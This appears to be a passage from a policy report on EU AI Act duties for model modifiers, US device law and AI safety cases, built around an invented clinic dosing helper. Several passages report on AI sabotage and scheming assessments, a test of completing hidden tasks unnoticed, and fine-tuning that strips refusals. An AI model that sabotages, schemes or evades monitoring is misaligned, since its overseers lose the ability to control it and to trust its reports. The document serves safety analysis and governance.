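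The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk.

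The Act sets heavier duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, human oversight and a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. The dates below come from the European Commission's *General FAQ* and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

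| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as employment and education | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027 |

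### How a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25 of the Act moves responsibility when somebody changes a system. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The last rule explicitly covers general-purpose systems.

Suppose the homework company sells its tutor only for explaining chemistry, and a school starts using it to grade exams. The Act lists evaluating what pupils have learned as a high-risk use, so the school becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it hasn't changed the code. The homework company stops being the provider of that particular system. The duties don't apply until December 2027, so a school that started grading with the tutor now would have about a year to prepare.

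A school that becomes the new provider can't meet a provider's duties without help, so the original provider must cooperate with it. Under the amended text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 25*, this cooperation includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. A tester needs much the same things to judge which earlier results still apply.

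The rule is clearest when somebody builds a new product. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose system to build a tool for ranking job applicants. That company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. (CERRE is a think tank, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that includes this paper.) If a company instead gives all its staff a general assistant, and the personnel department uses it to summarise CVs before ranking the candidates by hand, CERRE finds it unclear whether the same rule applies.

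Hacker and Holweg take a stricter view of a similar case. They think a company becomes a provider as soon as its personnel department runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening, even if a person checks the result. This rule is easy to apply, but it could turn many ordinary offices into providers. A looser rule would let staff get a ranking without making the company a provider, by asking for a "comparison" instead. A company could find out how much the assistant's summaries affect its shortlists by having recruiters assess the same 100 applications with and without them. If the shortlists differ substantially, the assistant is influencing who gets an interview, whatever the company calls the task.

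Responsibility is even harder to assign with agents, because an agent with access to a company's files might start assessing employees as part of a broader task, although nobody chose that purpose. CERRE notes that Article 25 is poorly suited to this. CERRE also points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved purpose to compare the new one with.

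Responsibility can also become unclear when nobody changes a purpose. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' surgical risk and another to monitor them for deterioration afterwards. The second system sets its alarms partly by the first system's score. If the first system's vendor releases a planned update that scores elderly patients more accurately, the alarms may perform worse even though the alarm system itself hasn't changed. The update may not count as a substantial modification.

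### The one-third threshold

Fine-tuning raises a separate question, because it can make a company the provider of a *model*. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) reserve this for modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, they use the amount of computing:

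computing for the modification > ⅓ × computing for the original training

For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. A fine-tune that uses 10²⁰ operations is below it by a factor of 100,000, but may still weaken the model's safety training.

When a company trains the whole model, the computing required is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so a modifier would need about a third as much text as the original developer used to reach the threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the threshold is about 5 trillion. The 100 everyday examples that made Llama-3.1-8B answer most harmful requests probably contain only 10,000 to 20,000 tokens.

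Someone who modifies a model often won't know how much computing the original took. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the guidelines provide substitute thresholds for this case: a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't.

#### What the threshold is good for

The threshold identifies companies that have trained a model so much that they have in effect made a new one. Such a company knows things about the new model that the original developer can't know, and it can probably afford to document them. The rule is also predictable, since a company can estimate how much computing it will use before it starts training. The Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so the threshold spares thousands of small companies from duties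 designed for large developers.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes training compute as a proxy for capability that regulators can use to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny. This use is reasonable because more training usually makes a model more capable. But the threshold is almost no help in judging whether a modified model is still safe.

A relative threshold also allows larger modifications as models grow. Someone could use 9 × 10²⁴ operations to modify the model in the example without crossing the threshold. That is 90 times the 10²³ operations that the Commission treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

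Even above the threshold, the modifier's ordinary duties cover only the modification. For example, it must document its changes and the new training data. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet the safety duties. The guidelines don't settle whether a company must add up several small modifications, so Orrick advises keeping a running total. The guidelines also aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

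#### Who answers for smaller changes

Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a general-purpose model after a modification below the threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider is, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. But the original provider may not know about the change, and the Act doesn't require the modifier to report it. Orrick therefore recommends contracts that oblige customers to report modifications, allow audits and cover any resulting fines.

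Such contracts suit a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service. They work badly for open-weight models, because a developer that wants the Act's open-source exemptions must let people use, modify and distribute the model freely. The Commission allows narrow restrictions on dangerous uses, but a developer might lose its exemptions if it required people to report every fine-tune.

Hacker and Holweg give an example of this gap, in which a company could fine-tune a model on hate speech and release a much more dangerous chatbot. If the company isn't a provider of the model, it has none of a model provider's duties, and the original developer has done nothing wrong. The duties for high-risk systems usually don't apply either, because a chatbot usually isn't one.

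They propose keeping the computing threshold but adding a "consequence scan", a structured check for major new risks. A company would become a provider if it failed either test. Fine-tuning on well-kept industrial data would normally pass, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not. A model that looks things up in an ordinary company archive would also pass, but one connected to a nuclear regulator's files might not.

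This is better than counting operations alone, but a scan that only examines the data would miss harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals. The company doing the scan would also have a financial reason to find nothing. A before-and-after safety test would be harder to fudge, especially if the original developer supplied the questions.

EU product guidance lets manufacturers skip tests on anything a modification doesn't affect. A mechanic who replaces a saw's blade guard can be fairly confident that the motor works as before, but a company that fine-tunes a model can find out which behaviour has changed only by testing the model.

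### The incentive to rule uses out

If duties depend on intended purpose, a developer can reduce its duties by specifying a narrower purpose. Article 25 creates a direct incentive to do this, because the original provider doesn't have to help a new provider under the general cooperation rule if it has "clearly specified" that its system must not become high-risk. The 2026 amendment made this exemption more explicit by adding cooperation to the duties it removes, alongside handing over documents.

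A developer can easily add a sentence to its usage policy excluding a use and, if nobody enforces it, may also keep the customers who ignore it. A school that used the system to grade exams in breach of the developer's terms would then be the provider of a high-risk system and have less right to the information it needs to test that system. The incentive to write such an exclusion is strongest when the developer doesn't intend to enforce it, because blocking grading would lose it the schools' money.

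The governments' position of December 2022 partly addressed this problem by letting developers exclude high-risk uses only in good faith, and not if they had sufficient reason to expect misuse. The final exemption has no such condition. CERRE notes that it is also unclear where developers must state the exclusion and whether they must support it with technical safeguards.

Excluding a use in the usage policy doesn't free developers from every duty. The duties on general-purpose models still apply, and advertising a use counts as evidence of intending it. A separate part of Article 25 requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the help they will give, and it has no exemption for excluded uses. Since the 2026 amendment, it explicitly mentions AI models. It is still uncertain how the two parts of Article 25 apply together when a customer ignores the exclusion.

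Commercial interests also limit how many uses developers exclude. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI bans medical work altogether, since hospitals are valuable customers. A small developer with few such customers would lose less business by banning it.

One part of the Digital Omnibus gives the provider's description more weight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) explains that an AI component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A component intended solely for convenience or efficiency doesn't qualify on that ground.

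The same law's new ban on systems that make sexual images without consent, or child sexual abuse material, depends much less on the provider's description. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems intended to make such images, and also systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A provider of a general image generator therefore can't comply just by forbidding the images in its terms. It has to take measures that work, such as filters and refusal training, and respond when people get around them.

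### Health chatbots under US device law

US medical device law also relies on stated use. Software generally counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks for that intention in labels, advertising and other evidence. A company might advertise one chatbot for explaining blood tests and another for detecting anaemia. The second is much more likely to count as a device, even if both run on the same weights and give the same answer.

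In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records, and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A user with chest pain can still ask whether they are having a heart attack. The FDA can consider other evidence of intended use, but a company still has reason to describe a health product carefully.

The intended reader also matters. US law exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals who can independently review the reasons. If an American clinic used the Lisbon clinic's dosing helper, the exemption might apply as long as nurses read the answers, but it would not apply if the maker offered the helper to patients.

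American doctors may use an approved device for an unapproved purpose, and the FDA doesn't assume that the maker intended that purpose merely because the maker knew about it. This relies on the doctor's training and the patient's right to sue. When someone asks a general chatbot about their own chest pain, no trained person reviews the answer before they read it. The EU's rules for AI models would at least require the developer to document its model, but they don't require anyone to check the model's advice about chest pain.

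### Regulate uses or models?

The grading example supports Wang, Selbst and colleagues' argument for focusing regulation on uses. Whether the tutor marks fairly depends on the exam, the pupils and the teacher who checks the grades. The model's developer knows none of these, so the duty to test grading belongs with whoever decides to use the tutor for it.

Their approach works less well when nobody declares the use. A person planning a biological attack won't apply for a conformity assessment, and an agent can start doing a regulated task without its owner deciding that it should. Some dangerous abilities also carry over to almost any product built on a model. One test of these abilities by the developer is cheaper and probably better than thousands by its customers. The EU was therefore right to add duties for model developers, although most of these duties concern documentation, and the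 safety duties cover only the models it considers most powerful.

When someone fine-tunes a model for a new purpose, the original developer has tested a different model, and the new use may not be regulated. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three ways governments could respond. They could directly regulate those who modify models, but this group is large and varied, and many in it lack information about the original model. They could require the original developers to limit risky modifications, though this might make developers too restrictive. Or they could rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law, which is the lightest option but may be too weak.

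Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now, some duties on original developers, and targeted rules for modifiers who could still raise risks to an unacceptable level. This is sensible, but the evidence on fine-tuning already justifies one modest requirement that modifiers repeat a basic safety test before offering a changed model to the public.

For hosted models, the developer could run that test automatically, because every fine-tuned copy is on its servers. It could warn the customer or refuse to activate a copy that had lost most of its refusals. For open-weight models, the company that sells or publishes the modified version would have to run the test and publish the results. People who experiment at home and share nothing could be exempt. This would take the homework company perhaps a day, and the school would learn whether the tutor it was about to buy still refuses what the original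 model refused.

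## Build a safety case that says when it expires

A good result on a safety test doesn't settle whether a school or clinic should use a product. In a safety case, a developer or deployer explains in writing why the test is relevant to that product and what else has to be true, so that other people can look for mistakes before anyone gets hurt.

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil companies and railways followed after fatal accidents in the late 1980s, and high-rise housing after 72 people died in the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). Regulators in these industries set goals and leave operators to show how they meet them, because operators know their own equipment best and detailed rules can quickly go out of date.

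### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "the dosing helper is acceptably safe". The context specifies the exact system, users, task and oversight that the claim covers. Sub-claims divide the top claim into checkable pieces, such as "nurses catch most of the wrong doses the helper proposes". Evidence, such as a test result, supports each of the lowest sub-claims. Assumptions are statements the argument relies on without proving, such as "the patient records give the right weights".

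Context is a formal part of a safety case. A widely cited British defence standard ties the argument to one "specific application in a specific operating environment". Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to diagram safety cases, has separate symbols for context and assumptions, with lines to the claims they affect. If the clinic in Lisbon opens its helper to patients, a reviewer can find "users: nurses" on the diagram and follow the lines to the claims that need rechecking.

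A safety case can still leave the assumed use unstated when it moves from evidence to claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published example that supports the claim "this AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack" with evidence but no argument connecting the two. Suppose the evidence is that a model failed a set of hacking tasks. This supports the claim only if those tasks resemble what real attackers would try, with the tools they would have. The author would have had to defend that assumption in the missing argument.

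The top claim can also be too broad. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind's top claim was that its model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, but the reasoning covered only harm from scheming in one internal setting. The reviewers recommended writing those limits into the claim, which is often the only part people quote.

### What the main arguments depend on

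Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) rely mainly on three arguments. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) summarises them as inability, control and trustworthiness.

An inability argument holds that the model can't cause the harm in any realistic setting. If it succeeds, the claim depends only on the model and still holds when the configuration, users, task or oversight change. But developers can easily rely on these conditions without meaning to. DeepMind presented its case as an inability argument, yet *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that it assumed Google's own oversight. Customers get the model without that oversight, so they can't reuse the argument.

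A control argument accepts that the model could do harm and relies on safeguards to prevent it. The argument depends on the configuration and the oversight, and often on the users. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons are a central safeguard. But Anthropic exempted some vetted users from these filters, and one life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions. For those users, the argument has to rely on the vetting.

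A trustworthiness argument is the claim that a model could do harm but wouldn't. It depends on the exact model, because fine-tuning can change its behaviour. It also depends on how closely the tests resembled the configurations and tasks the model will meet. Anthropic thought its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals that it pursued consistently across settings. The company was less sure about bad behaviour that appears only in unusual settings, because that evidence depended more on which scenarios it had tested.

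Barrett and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working for the most capable models and know of no published safety case based on trustworthiness that covers every deployment setting. That leaves most deployers with control arguments, which depend most on the deployer's own circumstances.

### Argue from the setting or from the model

Safety engineers at the University of York start from a system in its setting, an approach McDermid and colleagues call downstream safety. Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, it needs limits on how hard it can press against frail people who move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near. A list of the robot's abilities would be the same in both places, so it wouldn't show which safeguard the robot needs.

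The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument extends this approach to AI with four linked arguments. One weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. Another covers the whole system, including the people who oversee it. The other two cover the models inside it, one for models trained for a single purpose and one for general-purpose models. Habli and colleagues use the example of an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors worry that it might recommend a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose pressure is already high, so engineers penalise that recommendation in training. A reviewer can then trace how the clinical claim and the technical one support each other.

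Frontier developers start their safety analysis from the model, an approach McDermid and colleagues call upstream safety. These developers ask whether the model could help someone make a bioweapon or escape human control, whatever product it ends up in. One good analysis can then serve thousands of deployers and also cover deliberate misuse.

The upstream approach misses ordinary accidents. One influential framework that Feakins and colleagues discuss defines catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A helper that occasionally kills one child with a wrong dose would fall far below that threshold.

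The York approach has the opposite weakness, because it needs a setting to analyse. Car industry standards let a supplier assess a component before knowing which car it will go into, as long as the supplier states its assumptions. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* describes an assessment of this kind that one of its authors advised on, for an electric motor. A car might have four motors (one per wheel), three (one for each front wheel and one on the rear axle), or motors only at the back. Covering all these possibilities was harder than analysing one actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

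Feakins and colleagues also object that frontier developers concentrate on the decision to release a model. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and that firing birds into it is only one of many checks. They want a safety case that begins with design and continues until the system is retired, with separate arguments for development, deployment and what happens afterwards. This is a fair criticism of a case made entirely of test results, but it applies less to Anthropic's report, because Anthropic also argues from how it trained the model and from experience with earlier ones. AI developers also can't predict a model's behaviour from its design as well as engine makers can, so they have to rely more on tests.

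Neither school can show that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that robust evidence is lacking and that industries adopt the method mainly because it looks sensible. A safety case can also turn into paperwork that nobody uses, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

### What Anthropic's February 2026 report covers

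Anthropic's report has most of the parts of a safety case, though it isn't laid out as a formal one. It covers four catastrophic risks: sabotage by AI models, automated research that accelerates too fast to manage, known chemical or biological weapons, and new ones. Anthropic judged the risk from new weapons to be low, with substantial uncertainty, and the other three risks to be very low.

An appendix lists the company's models by category. The last column below is about alignment, which here means whether a model has goals or habits its developer didn't intend.

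| Models | Use | Alignment evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General use, and heavy use inside Anthropic | Full assessment |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | General use | Assessments in their system cards |
| Claude Gov | National security work, which Anthropic doesn't monitor | Short assessment of the Sonnet 4.5 version; others unknown |
| Models fine-tuned by Anthropic or customers | Limited, generally small-scale | Not evaluated |
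| Internal models | Research and producing training data | Short assessment of the most relevant one |

For fine-tuning products, Anthropic normally filters the training data and runs an automatic check for weakened safety training. It also thought these models posed little risk because they were less capable and less used. That may be right for catastrophes, but a software company that fine-tuned Claude for a clinic would find no alignment evidence about its own version in the report. The report would be even less help in judging whether the model might give wrong doses, because it covers only catastrophic risks.

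Much of the sabotage analysis concerns Claude's use inside Anthropic, where the model had more access than most customers would give it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes gaps that OpenAI found in the safeguards around its internal testing. A safety claim about released products does not cover internal testing.

Anthropic also lists the claims its sabotage argument relies on and, for each claim, events that would put that claim in doubt. The table gives some of these claims and events.

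| Claim | Event that would put it in doubt |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited every widely deployed model | Broad use of a newly fine-tuned model |
| The safeguards can cope with the model's abilities | A score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of completing a hidden task unnoticed |
| Many people can see what the model does | A risky deployment that fewer than 25 technical staff can meaningfully observe |
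| Progress is gradual | A model with at least five times as much trial-and-error training as the last |
| No major government relies heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions | "Credible evidence" that one relies on any language model in this way |

Most of these events are specific enough to check, which is rare in such documents. However, the SHADE-Arena threshold is generous. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 18 per cent when it could reason first and 16 per cent when it couldn't, so a new model could score three times as high without crossing it. Outsiders also can't check some of the conditions, such as how many staff can observe a deployment.

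The audit condition exempts updates that use less than 5 per cent of the original model's fine-tuning compute, provided Anthropic has good reason to expect no substantial change in behaviour. The second requirement matters more, because fine-tuning on the 100 everyday examples that removed most refusals in the experiments by Guo and colleagues would probably have used far less than 5 per cent.

Another event on the list is the arrival of a new model whose reasoning has improved as much as that of the best models did over three months in early 2025. At that pace, such a model would appear within a few months, and the argument would expire. Anthropic planned to publish a new report every three to six months. It has since released more capable models, which the February conclusions don't cover.

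### Finish the clinic's safety case

The company behind the dosing helper can now write its own case. All the figures in this example are invented.

The top claim is that the June version of the model, with the current system prompt, patient records and drug reference, is acceptably safe for nurses at one Lisbon clinic who use it in Portuguese to propose doses, as long as a nurse checks each dose. "Acceptably safe" means that a seriously wrong dose reaches a patient no more than once in 5,000 prescriptions, the clinic's rate before it had the helper, and that somebody who misuses an account gets no significant help with a serious crime. Six sub-claims support the top claim.

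- The helper rarely proposes a seriously wrong dose. A pharmacist checked its proposals for 10,000 past prescriptions and found 10 serious errors.
- Nurses catch most of these errors. In a drill with imaginary patients, they caught 380 of 400 planted ones.
- Only the clinic's nurses use the helper. The company compared the login records with the staff list.
- The patient records and the drug reference are correct. The clinic checked a sample of records against the patients themselves.
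- The model gives little help with biological weapons. The developer's specialists tested this, and the company has a summary of their findings.
- The developer watches for abuse. The company planted some violations and measured how quickly the developer responded.

The first two sub-claims combine into an estimate for the first part of the top claim:

wrong doses that reach patients = helper's error rate × share of errors that nurses miss

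This is 0.001 × 0.05, or 1 in 20,000 prescriptions. Even if both rates are at the top of their plausible ranges, about 0.18% and 7.6%, it is about 1 in 7,000, which still meets the target.

The estimate assumes that nurses are as good at catching the helper's real errors as they are at catching planted ones. Safety engineers would look for common causes, which McDermid and colleagues describe as single problems that make several parts fail together. Suppose a record gives a child's weight as 41 kilograms instead of 14. The helper proposes nearly three times the right dose, and a nurse who checks it against the same record sees nothing wrong. If there are reasons like this why nurses can't detect one in four of the helper's serious errors, the rate rises to about 1 in 3,500 and the clinic misses its target. Weighing each child again before giving a risky drug would do more to fix this than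 improving the model.

#### Three changes to the helper

Suppose the company first rewrites the system prompt to make the answers shorter. It then fine-tunes the model on 5,000 of the clinic's notes. Finally, it moves the model to the clinic's own server. The developer's licence allows this, but the developer can't monitor the model there.

| Sub-claim | New system prompt | Fine-tuning on 5,000 notes | Move to the clinic's server |
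|---|---|---|---|
| The helper rarely proposes a seriously wrong dose | Retest | Retest | Survives after a spot check |
| Nurses catch most errors | Retest, since short answers may hide mistakes | Retest with the new model's own errors | Survives |
| Only nurses use the helper | Survives | Survives | Lapses until someone tests the new logins |
| Records and drug reference are correct | Survives | Survives | Check that updates reach the server |
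| The model gives little help with biological weapons | Survives | Survives only if it didn't depend on refusals | Survives only if it didn't depend on the developer's filters |
| The developer watches for abuse | Survives | Survives while the developer hosts the model | Lapses |

The company needs to know whether the developer's weapons claim rests on the model's inability or on its refusals. Clinical notes are unlikely to teach a model about weapons, so a finding that it lacks the knowledge should still hold after fine-tuning. If the model had the knowledge but refused to share it, the company has to test the refusals again. After the move, the clinic has to replace the developer's monitoring with its own, or drop the claim that relies on monitoring and show that the top claim holds without it.

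Fine-tuning may also cause the model to memorise parts of the notes and repeat one patient's details while answering a question about another. None of the six sub-claims covers this hazard, so the company needs a new sub-claim, with tests that try to extract names and diagnoses.

#### Expiry conditions and triggers

An expiry condition ends a claim automatically, without discussion of whether the change mattered. A trigger is a measurement that requires someone to investigate. The company needs both because it can list some changes in advance but will notice others only through their effects.

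| Sub-claim | Expires when | Trigger for review |
|---|---|---|
| The helper rarely proposes a seriously wrong dose | The model, prompt or tools change | Nurses correct 18 or more doses in a week |
| Nurses catch most errors | The screen layout or checking procedure changes | Nurses miss 6 of 50 planted errors in a monthly drill, or correct 3 or fewer real doses in a week |
| Only nurses use the helper | The clinic opens it to patients or another site | One login by somebody who isn't on the staff list |
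| Records and drug reference are correct | The reference is more than 30 days old | Two wrong weights in a monthly sample of 100 records |
| The model gives little help with biological weapons | The weights change or the helper gets a new tool, unless the developer confirms the finding | The developer or an outside tester publishes a worse result |
| The developer watches for abuse | Hosting moves | No response to a planted violation within 48 hours |

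The whole case should also have an end date, in case something changes that nobody thought to list. Barrett and colleagues wrote a trial safety case for RobotCorp, an imaginary robot maker that wants to use an AI coding agent. Their top claim is valid for three months. If the underlying model changes during that time, the agent can't add code to the product until the team has validated the new version. The clinic could switch the helper off until the company has retested it, provided nurses still know how to work out doses without it.

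### Update the case with live data

A dynamic safety case connects claims like these to monitoring data. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the software marks the affected sub-claim, and every higher claim that relies on it, as doubtful. This addresses the concern of Feakins and colleagues, who argue that a safety case should continue after release. But methods for frontier models are still immature, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls for further research on when and how developers should update their cases after deployment.

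Choosing a threshold is a statistical problem. Suppose the helper proposes 500 doses a week and nurses normally correct 2 per cent of them, mostly for minor reasons, which makes about 10 corrections a week. A threshold of 18 corrections a week would then produce a false alarm about once every year and a half. If the correction rate doubled, the alarm would have about a 70 per cent chance of going off in any given week and a 91 per cent chance of going off at least once in two weeks. A threshold of 12 would catch the problem sooner but produce a false alarm about every three weeks, and the staff would soon ignore it.

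Few corrections can also be a bad sign, because nurses who have learned to trust the helper may have stopped checking. The count also leaves out any error that a nurse missed. A pharmacist could look for those in a sample of completed prescriptions, but serious errors are so rare that the clinic would need about 15,000 prescriptions without one, or 30 weeks of work, to be confident of meeting its target. The company can therefore use live data to detect a change long before it can use them to confirm the top claim.

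Somebody also needs the authority to act on a warning. If the manager who promised the clinic a working helper can raise the threshold from 18 to 25 after a bad week, the monitoring won't protect anyone. The company should record every threshold change and the reason for it, and let the clinic's pharmacist switch the helper off.

### When the developer holds the evidence

The main objection to this is that deployers rarely have the evidence they need. The company can test doses and nurses, but the developer has the details of the weapons tests, the red-teamers' failed attacks and the plans for the next update. Without these, a deployer can't judge whether the developer's findings apply to its product.

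In the RobotCorp trial, Barrett and colleagues tried to use DeepMind's safety case as one component of a safety case for a fictional company. DeepMind's case covered use inside Google, and its reviewers had interpreted severe harm as losses above $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The case also had unresolved objections. After 12 weeks, the team had changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more safeguards and evidence. That was a sensible outcome, but a small software firm with a customer waiting may not be willing to wait for them.

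Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply component safety cases with their models, as suppliers do in other safety-critical industries. Railway suppliers, for example, state the conditions under which their safety claims hold and what the buyer must do to meet them. A model developer could similarly guarantee its finding about weapons as long as the model's tools only read data and the deployer keeps a particular filter on. It could also describe how the model tends to fail, so that each deployer doesn't have to discover this.

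The electric motor example suggests that a developer couldn't do this well for every use. A component case makes most sense for dangerous abilities that carry over between products, and much less for doses, where the company and the clinic know more than the developer. Developers will also want to keep some details from attackers and competitors, and Anthropic redacted parts of its February report for both reasons. An independent assessor could read the full evidence and confirm to deployers which conditions it supports.

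If the developer won't provide any of this, the company should list the developer's findings, with their dates, as assumptions rather than evidence. It can also watch for unannounced changes, for instance by giving the helper the same 200 imaginary patients every night and comparing the answers with the previous night's. If far more answers change than usual, the developer has probably updated the model, and the claim about wrong doses expires until the company tests it again.
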